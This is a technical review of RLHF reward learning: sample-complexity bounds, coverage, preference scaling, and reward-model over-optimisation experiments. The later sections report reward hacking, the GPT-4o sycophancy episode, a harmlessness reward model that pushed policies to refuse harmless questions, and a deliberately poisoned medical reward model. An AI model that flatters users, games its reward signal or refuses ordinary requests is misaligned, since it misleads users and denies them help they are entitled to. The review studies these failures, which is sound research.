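$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2.$$

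With $n$ trajectories and returns between 0 and 1, $\hat r$ predicts a policy's expected return with an error of at most order $H^{3/2}\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{sa}}/n}$, times a term that depends on the number of candidate rewards. The $n$ required for an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore grows like $H^3 C_{\mathrm{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$. Developers can use $\hat r$ to fill in the step rewards of a second set of trajectories, then run any algorithm that requires step rewards. The simplest version needs good coverage of every policy the algorithm might output, while a pessimistic algorithm, which assigns low returns where data are scarce, needs good coverage only of the best policy.

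The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. Let $f = r - \hat r$ be the error at each step, and $f(\tau)$ its sum along a trajectory. Least squares makes $f(\tau)$ small on the reference policy's trajectories, but a large overestimate early on might cancel a large underestimate later. A new policy could then encounter one error without the other. The change-of-measure lemma limits this danger. Ignoring logarithmic factors,

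$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big] \lesssim H^3\, C_{\mathrm{sa}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

The argument uses the Markov property:

1. Take a state that the reference policy visits often. Given that state, what happened before it is independent of what happens after it.
2. If the error accumulated before the state varied widely, the later steps could not reliably cancel the variation, and the total error would vary too. Since the total error is small, the error before the state must be nearly constant, and so must the error after it.
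3. States that break this rule must be rare under the reference policy. The new policy visits them at most $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ times as often.
4. On trajectories that avoid those states, the accumulated error is nearly fixed at every step, so the total stays small.

In the example, suppose $\hat r$ is too high by 1 for both actions at step 1 and too low by 1 for both at step 2. These errors, a case of potential shaping, cancel under every policy, so they do no harm. If $\hat r$ overvalued only A at step 1, later coin flips could not consistently cancel the error, and it would show up in the totals.

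To learn from preferences, Jia and colleagues replace least squares with the Bradley–Terry loss. If returns lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, the error in the difference between two policies' returns is at most of order $H^{3/2} V_{\max} e^{2V_{\max}}\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{sa}}/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. They prove a similar bound for DPO, for which earlier bounds depended on trajectory coverage. The DPO theorem still restricts trajectory ratios, because it assumes that $|\log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau))|$ never exceeds $V_{\max}/\beta$.

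### Why the gain disappears for text

Jia and colleagues note, however, that the last state in the token-level process contains the trajectory, so state-action coverage essentially reduces to trajectory coverage. On a prefix tree the two are exactly equal, because each final state-action pair occurs in only one trajectory.

If the state in the example lists all the choices so far, the ratio is 2 after one choice, 4 after two and $2^{20}$ after all 20. The theorem still holds, but its bound contains a factor of about a million, compared with 2 when the state was a step counter. The improvement is useful when many paths lead to the same state, as in robotics.

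Step labels would not solve this problem. If the reward can depend arbitrarily on the prefix, a label for one prefix provides no evidence about another, so even a learner with step labels has to visit the right prefix. The two kinds of feedback still require comparable amounts of data, but both can require exponentially many trajectories.

Restricting the possible rewards can help. Suppose the total reward must be a constant plus a fixed amount for each choice, which depends only on the choice and its position. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's squared error on the sequence of 20 As is then at most 21 times its average squared error on coin-flip sequences. This holds even if the state stores the full history, because the reward model can't use it.

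### The price of a single label

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) determine the size of the polynomial factor for rewards between 0 and 1 per step, so that returns lie between 0 and $H$. Each trajectory gets one noisy label, also between 0 and $H$, whose expected value is the true return. Their pessimistic algorithm, OPAC, fits step rewards and values together. If its function classes are rich enough, it needs on the order of $H^4 C_{\mathrm{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors.

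They also prove that no algorithm can improve on $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case, even when $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is at most 2. Their hard case resembles the 20 choices, with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions. With a reward label at every step, the known lower bound is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Replacing the $H$ labels with one for the whole trajectory therefore increases the data required in the worst case by a factor of $H$.

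A rough calculation explains the fourth power. If the noise in a label is about as large as $H$, the learner can use $n$ trajectories to estimate the effect of each choice to within about $H/\sqrt n$. It can get choices with smaller effects wrong, and $H$ such mistakes lower the score by about $H^2/\sqrt n$ in total. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $n = H^4/\varepsilon^2$. This result depends on the noise being as large as the whole score. If the noise were a sum of independent errors of size 1 at each step, its standard deviation would be about $\sqrt H$, and the same calculation would give $H^3/\varepsilon^2$.

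The preference version of OPAC changes only how it fits the reward. The leading term of its error is still $H^2\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{sa}}/n}$, multiplied by constants that describe the comparison model. These constants depend on how the model behaves for returns from 0 to $H$, so they stay fixed as $H$ grows only if longer trajectories don't have larger score differences, or if choices become less sensitive to those differences to compensate.

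The two papers are consistent. Jia and colleagues claim equivalence only up to polynomial factors and leave open whether these factors can be removed. Ren and Xie show that one factor of $H$ cannot be. The earlier paper's upper bound scales as $H^3$ with error measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the later paper's scales as $H^4$ with error measured on a scale from 0 to $H$. An error of $\varepsilon$ on the second scale is an error of $\varepsilon/H$ on the first, so the earlier bound becomes $H^5 C_{\mathrm{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ in Ren and Xie's units, and OPAC improves on it by a factor of $H$. Both bounds contain $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$, so both become exponential on a prefix tree without further restrictions.

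### When every step must succeed

These bounds assume that the return is a sum. Ren and Xie also study tasks in which each step succeeds or fails and a trajectory scores 1 only if every step succeeds. Any offline learner may then need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even with deterministic transitions and $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ of at most 2. In the worst case, the expected shortfall after $n$ trajectories is at least

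$$\tfrac14\big(1 - n \cdot 2^{1-H}\big).$$

For $H = 20$, bringing this bound down to 1/8 takes $2^{18}$, or 262,144, trajectories.

The 20 choices now work like a combination lock, because a failed attempt gets the label 0 whether 19 choices were right or none. With a label for each step, a single attempt would reveal all 20 correct choices, because if A is wrong at some step, B must be right.

The exponential data requirement is another form of the one from the prefix tree. If the state is a step counter, coverage is good but the objective isn't a sum over steps. Storing the history in the state and giving the whole reward at the end makes the objective a sum, but raises $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ from 2 to $2^{20}$.

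A mathematical proof is all-or-nothing in this way. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) gives the example of 100 steps that are each correct 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are correct, but all 100 are correct only 37% of the time. Emadi also analyses how evidence about an early step weakens as later steps reduce the difference between a good and a bad start. In one calculation with 10,000 samples, final outcomes are informative about steps up to 47 steps before the end if each step retains 85% of the signal, and up to 72 if each retains 90%. Emadi argues that Jia and colleagues' result does not apply to this setting, because coverage worsens exponentially with the horizon.

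Fading evidence about an early step does little harm when later steps undo most of the effect of a mistake there. But the lock shows that a step can matter greatly and still be almost undetectable in the data. When every choice is a coin flip, getting the first one right raises the chance of opening the lock from 0 to only $2^{-19}$. For a policy that already gets the other 19 right, the first choice determines whether the lock opens.

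### Exponential dependence on the reward range

Learning from preferences brings a second exponential, the factor $e^{2V_{\max}}$ in Jia and colleagues' bound. They call it a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley–Terry model. It arises because the logistic curve flattens as the score difference grows, so that large differences produce almost the same choices. Estimating a difference $\Delta$ with a standard error of $\delta$ takes about $1/(\delta^2\sigma'(\Delta))$ comparisons, where $\sigma'(\Delta) = \sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$ is the slope of the curve. For a standard error of 0.1, this gives:

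| Score difference | Better response wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million |

When developers compare two good responses with a very bad one, the results hardly show which good response is better, because both comparisons fall on the flat part of the curve. For example, responses with scores of 10 and 11 would both beat a response with a score of 0 almost every time.

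The theoretical factor is much larger than the one in the table. The error contains a factor of $e^{2V_{\max}}$, so the number of comparisons contains a factor of $e^{4V_{\max}}$, which is about 160,000 when $V_{\max} = 3$. In the table, increasing the difference from 0 to 3 multiplies the number of comparisons by less than 6.

Choices can also be uninformative when labellers pick each response about half the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers labellers who overlook a real difference because it takes effort to notice, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer. When attention is low, reducing it to a tenth means it takes a hundred times as many labels to tell which response is better. The number of labels is therefore a poor measure of how much information a dataset contains.

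### Choosing comparisons during training

In online learning, the learner can collect comparisons of its own latest responses. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show how to run an ordinary reward-based algorithm on these comparisons. Their interface keeps a set of rewards that are consistent with the comparisons so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory, the interface checks whether all the rewards in the set give roughly the same difference between that trajectory and one fixed trajectory. If they do, it returns that difference without collecting new comparisons. Otherwise, it collects repeated human comparisons of the two trajectories and removes the rewards that no longer fit.

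If the underlying algorithm tolerates small reward errors, learning from preferences takes no more episodes than learning from real rewards. The number of human comparisons depends on how complex the reward is, not on how many episodes the algorithm runs. It also scales with $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that links scores to choices. Under Bradley–Terry, $\alpha$ shrinks exponentially as the range of returns grows, so in this analysis a small number of comparisons is enough only when that range is small.

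Pacchiano and colleagues bound the regret of their learner, which runs two policies in each of $T$ rounds. Regret here is the average shortfall of the two policies from the best one, summed over all rounds. The latent score is a linear function of $d$ known features of the whole trajectory. If the learner knows the transitions, as language model developers do, its regret is of order $|\mathcal{S}|\,H\,d\,\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms. The average shortfall per round then falls like $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. With unknown transitions, the bound becomes

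$$\big(\sqrt d + H^2 + |\mathcal{S}|\big)\sqrt{dT} + \sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|\,TH}.$$

Both versions contain the number of states $|\mathcal{S}|$. For text, this is the number of prefixes, so the guarantee is of little practical use for language models.

Online learners can avoid the exponential dependence on the reward range by choosing better opponents. For example, a learner can measure a score difference of 10 by comparing neighbors in a chain of responses whose scores rise in steps of 1, then adding the ten estimated differences. This takes about 51,000 comparisons in total for a standard error of 0.1, whereas comparing the two ends directly takes 2.2 million. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea in an algorithm called SE-POPO. The algorithm trains a policy against a fixed opponent,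 makes the result the next opponent, and repeats this about $R_{\max}$ times, where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range.

They prove that if preference probabilities are linear in known features, the number of samples grows like $R_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$. The exponential is therefore avoidable when the learner can choose what to compare, so the description of it as fundamental needs qualification. The seventh power is still large. For $R_{\max} = 10$, $R_{\max}^7$ is ten million, while $e^{R_{\max}}$ is about 22,000.

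The experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used a reward model in place of human labellers. One experiment tested the choice of opponent using ordinary iterative DPO. After three rounds, the model beat its starting version 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the current model, and 89.4% when one came from the reference model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, SE-POPO scored 40.1 after adjustment for length, compared with 36.1 for iterative DPO. On new prompts like those in training, the win rates were 73.3% for SE-POPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO. The gains are in the predicted direction but modest.

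A learner that explores still needs coverage. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference policy's coverage with coverability, the best coverage that any data distribution could provide. With returns between 0 and 1, about $C_{\mathrm{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough, and comparisons give the same rate up to constants. For the 20 choices, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is 2 with a step counter but $2^{20}$ on the full prefix tree, because there the data would have to cover every possible ending.

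The same paper shows that restricting the form of the reward doesn't always make trajectory-level feedback efficient. It constructs problems with only two steps, known transitions and a reward with $d$ unknown parameters. With step labels, these problems can be learned from about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, but with labels for whole trajectories, the number of episodes required is exponential in $d$. The linear reward in the 20-choice example was easier to learn because every sequence was informative about every parameter, whereas most outcomes in these problems, as in the lock, reveal almost nothing.

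Fresh comparisons also cost more than existing ones, because labellers must be available throughout training. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) therefore add a batch of old comparisons to the new ones at each update. They prove that for processes with a linear structure, this combination can beat the lower bounds for purely offline and purely online learning. The old data don't have to cover the best policy, because the model can explore what they lack.

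### What the bounds imply for pretrained models

A pretrained model is a much better reference policy than one that chooses by coin flip. If it gives each of the target's 20 choices a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.5, the trajectory ratio falls from a million to 1.2. Over 500 tokens at 0.99 each, the ratio would be about 150. But small differences per token matter at that length. At 0.9 per token, the ratio would be nearly $10^{23}$.

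These figures also assume that only one exact text is acceptable, whereas most prompts have many good responses. With the usual KL penalty, the target distribution reweights the reference policy by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. Whatever the response length, its trajectory ratio is at most $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the scores. For a range of 3, this bound is about 20 with $\beta = 1$ but about $10^{13}$ with $\beta = 0.1$, so it is of little use when the penalty is weak.

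Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace the worst-case ratio with a probability:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

The coverage profile is the share of the target policy's responses that the model $\hat\pi$ writes at most $1/N$ times as often as the target does. A few badly covered responses do not dominate this measure. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a small value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling to succeed, where best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

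They also prove that next-token training can give good coverage of the training distribution, and that this coverage need not worsen as sequences get longer. In experiments on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence from that distribution grew in proportion to sequence length, but coverage at the end of training didn't worsen. The result assumes that the training text contains good responses to the task with reasonable probability. It applies most directly to best-of-$N$ sampling, and the role of coverage in reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO is less well understood.

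The polynomial bounds poorly predict how many labels a developer needs. For responses of 500 tokens, $C_{\mathrm{sa}} = 2$ and a tolerated error of a tenth of the maximum return, the formula $H^4 C_{\mathrm{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ gives 50 million trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms. InstructGPT's reward model learned something useful from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. In the hard case behind the bound, every step has a separate unknown effect, whereas a reward model that starts from a pretrained network can apply what it learned from one response to many others. Ren and Xie point out that theorists can account for this by measuring coverage only on the functions the learner might use, though their own theorems keep the simpler ratio.

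The exponential results correspond to a practical limit. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight responses contains a correct one less than 0.1% of the time. Labelling the other groups more carefully would not reveal the solution, so developers would have to draw many more samples, start from easier problems, reward partial progress or supply a worked example.

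## Optimising an estimated reward with no true reward to check it against

A reward model is most likely to misjudge rare responses, because preference data contain few of them and their scores are mostly extrapolation. Policy training then raises the probability of the highest-scoring responses, including those whose scores are too high. Over-optimisation begins when the quality developers care about starts to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising.

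### One wrong score in a thousand

Suppose the reference policy generates a certain response once in a thousand attempts. The reward model correctly gives every other response a score of 2, but it gives this one 10 when it should get 0. About 0.2% of pairs drawn from the reference policy include this response, so a test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about two that could reveal the error.

The best policy under the usual objective multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ and rescales. The rare response therefore gets the probability

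$$\frac{0.001\,e^{8/\beta}}{0.001\,e^{8/\beta} + 0.999}.$$

| $\beta$ | Probability of the rare response | Average score from the reward model | Average deserved score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7% | 2.06 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 5.2% | 2.41 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 75% | 7.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

Developers see only the third column, where the worst policy looks like the best. A large $\beta$ limits the damage, but it would equally hold back a rare response that really deserved a reward of 10. Best-of-$N$ sampling has the same weakness. It selects the faulty response 0.8% of the time with 8 samples and 63% of the time with 1,000.

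Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A low enough average error in the reward model on the data distribution guarantees that the resulting policy has low regret, meaning that its true return is close to the best possible. But for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions exist on which a reward model can have that error and still produce a policy with high regret.

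The average error can stay small because it weights each error by how often the response appears in the data. In the example, a score that is wrong by 10 adds 0.01 to the average error. If the response occurred once in a million attempts, it would add only 0.00001. Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures persist when training penalises departures from the reference policy. These worst-case results don't measure how often real reward models fail in this way, but they show that low test error alone can't rule out such failures.

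### Where the KL penalty stops helping

In the example, $\beta = 4$ was enough because the wrong score was only 8 above the others. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors that can be arbitrarily large. It splits the score into the response's true value and an error, and shows that the outcome depends on the error's tail under the reference policy. The tail is heavy if the chance that the error exceeds $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

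Their proof constructs a policy that cheats cheaply. Choose a threshold $t$ and make responses that score above it occur with probability $10/t$. This contributes at least 10 to the average score. If $q(t)$ is the reference policy's probability of exceeding the threshold, the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\log\frac{10/t}{q(t)}.$$

| Threshold | Divergence if $q(t) = 1/t^2$ (heavy tail) | Divergence if $q(t) = e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
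|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00016 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains 10 points while barely diverging from the reference policy. The two behave alike nearly all the time, so if true values have a light tail, their average hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove this for processes with deterministic transitions and a return that depends only on the final state. The token-level process meets these conditions when a reward model scores the text at the end.

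They also prove a more positive result. If the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and they think real reward models violate it. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on a recognisable kind of text.

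To see which case applies in practice, the researchers scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found little to exploit. Writing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would add about 13 units of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are encouraging for the reward model they examined most closely, but they don't rule out moderate errors like the one in the example, where a finite mistake was enough to ruin the policy.

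### A reward model in the role of the truth

When the only data are choices, researchers cannot track the true reward during training. To study optimisation anyway, they treat a large "gold" reward model as the true reward. The gold model labels pairs of responses, a smaller proxy reward model learns from the labels, and optimisation uses only the proxy. Researchers can then score any response with the gold model and measure how its score changes during optimisation. The hidden rewards in Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks served the same purpose.

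Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, established this design for language models. Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They then optimised against each proxy with PPO or best-of-$N$ sampling.

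The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that two formulas fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-$N$, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and returns to its starting level at 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

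They explain the two constants by two kinds of error. If the proxy equalled the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting high proxy scores would partly select for noise. If the noise and the gold score had equal variance, half of the apparent gain would be real. Such noise slows the rise in the gold score but never makes it fall, so it can account only for $a$. They attribute the fall, and most of $b$, to text unlike the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even where it no longer helps.

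Larger proxies and more data both raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty worked like stopping early, because the gold score at a given divergence was the same whatever the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

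### Replications in 2025 and 2026

Later studies found over-optimisation with other models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, 70- and 160-million-parameter proxies, and a 410-million-parameter policy. After a single round of data collection and training, the gold score collapsed at a divergence of about 200 and became negative. Other researchers have found the same rise and fall with DPO, which has no separate reward model.

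The last finding comes from the literature review by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who study how the amount of preference data limits the achievable gain. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. They prove that no method that uses $M$ comparisons and stays within a divergence of $K$ can raise the average true reward by more than

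$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The divergence limits the gain until $K$ reaches about $\log(pM)$. After that, only more data can raise the ceiling, and it does so very slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling from $3.8s$ to $5.2s$. Doubling the useful divergence requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

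Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$N$ sampling reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The slow growth is therefore well supported, but the square root isn't, because $\log M$ explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for this proxy.

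Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Part of the gain may come from this greater variety. The researchers only selected or reweighted samples from the reference policy, so the law still needs testing on policies trained with reinforcement learning.

### What a synthetic truth can show

A gold model isolates one source of failure, the gap between a reward function and an estimate learned from preference labels generated with it. It also avoids the very large number of human judgements needed to trace a whole curve. The gold reward rises and then falls across different gold models, proxies and optimisers, which is strong evidence that estimation error alone can cause over-optimisation.

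An experiment with a synthetic gold model can't test whether human preferences come from a reward, because the gold model supplies one by construction. Its preferences therefore have no Condorcet cycles and no disagreement between labellers. Such an experiment also can't show the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that satisfied its human judges by learning to look as if it were grasping a ball. An experiment with a gold model would count such a trick as success if the gold model also scored it highly.

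The two reward models may also share mistakes, since they often have similar architectures and training data. If both overrate confident answers, the gold score will rise as the policy becomes overconfident, and the measured over-optimisation will be too small. The gold model was trained on a limited set of texts, so its scores are also extrapolations when the policy's outputs are very different from those texts. The exact divergence at which a gold score peaks is therefore a poor guide to when developers should stop training on human data.

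### Other stand-ins for the truth

Outside such experiments, developers rely on several indirect measures. Each works only under an assumption that the measure itself can't test:

| Measure | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences | The test pairs resemble what the trained model will write |
| Win rate judged by people | The judges notice what matters and have similar wishes to the users |
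| Win rate judged by a language model | The judge doesn't share the reward model's errors |
| Downstream tests, such as mathematics or programming | Skills with a test are a good guide to qualities without one |
| Ratings from users | What pleases users immediately is also good for them |

Held-out accuracy is also limited by disagreement among labellers. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models to predict labellers' choices in HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. None reached 0.74 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Adding four features, including the response's length and whether it was a refusal, raised the best result to 0.84, so the choices were more predictable than the first results suggested. But a reward model that predicts choices better by using length may be easier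 to exploit with long answers.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy usually writes. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement grows as the variance of these scores shrinks, rising tenfold when the variance falls to a thousandth of its original value. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore improve a policy more slowly than one that ranks most pairs wrongly but gives a very high score to one good response.

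An experiment tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with the reward model ArmoRM serving as the true reward. The table compares proxy rewards trained on the policy's own responses, proxy rewards trained on responses from an existing dataset, and a version of the true reward that keeps every ranking but compresses the scores.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
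|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, dataset responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed truth improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, one proxy worked better than the truth itself. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse, as over-optimisation predicts. Proxies that were accurate on the dataset's responses but not on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation, so developers should at least measure accuracy on text from the model they are going to train.

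User ratings failed publicly when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company adds that user feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI had checked the update with benchmarks, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and trials with a small number of users, according to the newsletter Interconnects. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model, but their approval couldn't reveal that it was flattering and agreeing with them too much.

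Downstream tests don't depend on approval, but they cover only part of what people want. Pásztor and colleagues' follower won more comparisons than their leader but followed precise instructions less accurately, a trade-off that neither result would have shown alone.

### When reward models learn something else

In several recent cases, reward signals have favoured something their developers did not intend. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes one case involving a reward model for harmlessness. Policies trained with a strong emphasis on this reward refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these refusals positively, while a second reward model that had played no part in training scored them negatively. The problem didn't occur on a dataset of harmful prompts, where refusing was right. The reward model had apparently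 learned to score refusal itself highly, which a test using only harmful prompts would not reveal.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports another case, in which mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the increase to the training of a "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. Further training spread the goblin mentions to other modes.

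OpenAI explains in *Where the goblins came from* that it removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and goblins became more common again in that model. This error was unusually easy to detect because anyone can count how often a word appears. A slight preference for overconfident explanations would be much harder to notice and trace.

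Reward models can also react to wording that shouldn't change their preference. In an example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model preferred "August 2, 1776" to "July 4, 1776" as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. The preference reversed when the researchers added a warning to the first answer that it might be misleading and a note to the second that it was helpful and safe. Another example, about drinking alcohol, is stronger evidence because the researchers only paraphrased the two responses, whereas a false warning arguably makes an answer worse. They kept rewriting until the preference flipped, so this method proves that such reversals exist but doesn't show that they are common.

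Standard benchmarks can miss much larger faults. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, deliberately trained an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which the harmful answer was labelled "preferred". They then tested it on 799 new pairs covering eight kinds of advice, including medicine, law and home safety. The share of pairs in which it scored the harmful answer higher rose from 0% to 87.6%. A control model trained to favour polite medical answers scored the harmful answer higher in only 9.5% of pairs.

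The harmful model's overall score on RewardBench 2, a common benchmark for reward models, fell only from 83.8 to 78.5, which was still higher than the score of an unmodified Skywork model built on Qwen. Its safety score fell by 11 points, a clearer sign of the problem, but only someone who had the original score could see the drop. The experiment shows that a reward model can have such a reversal and still get a respectable benchmark score, which is a concern for developers who download reward models made by others. Because the sabotage was deliberate, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such reversals.

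### Collecting fresh comparisons

One remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and continue optimising the policy. In the opening example, once the rare response makes up 75% of the output, labellers will see it often and reject it. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that the constants in their formula are the same in every round. Splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds then adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four.

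Wolf and colleagues tested the idea over four rounds, each with new comparisons on 1,000 prompts. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but most versions improved little after the third round, and none eliminated it. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. This version also had the most data, but fresh data helped even when the amount stayed constant. Training on only the latest round's comparisons prevented the collapse seen after the first round.

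Restarting each round from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, so better reward models did not repair a policy that had already gone wrong. The experiments used small models, with a gold model as the labeller. With human labellers, fresh comparisons correct only the errors that people notice. If the labellers like flattery, each new round will train the reward model to keep scoring it highly.

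### Ensembles and cautious scores

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. Suppose three of them score the rare response 10, 2 and 1, and all score every other response 2. With $\beta = 1$, averaging the scores reduces the probability of the rare response from 75% to 1%, and using the lowest score reduces it to 0.04%. But if all three score it 10, neither method helps. An ensemble protects against errors that differ between its members, but reward models trained on the same preferences may share errors.

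In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using only the newest one. With the larger proxies, averaging and taking the lowest score both improved, and by the fourth round they approached the results of pooling all the data. Aouad and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which ensembles or pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues say in the title of one of these studies that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

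Capping the score is a simpler precaution, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure. In the opening example, a cap of 4 would keep the rare response at 0.7% even with $\beta = 1$. However, a cap also gives the same reward to every response that scores above it, so training can't teach the policy to prefer the better ones among them.

### Replacing part of the reward with checkers

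Where a program can judge the result, developers can replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, which leaves fewer tasks on which a learned reward can be over-optimised. But in *Where and What to Reward?*, checkers lagged far behind reward models on open-ended tasks, so developers still depend on reward models for qualities such as tone and helpfulness.

Policies can also learn to exploit the quirks of an automatic checker, but in mathematics, grading the same answers with a stricter program can reveal this. For tone or helpfulness, the additional check has to come from another reward model or from more people.
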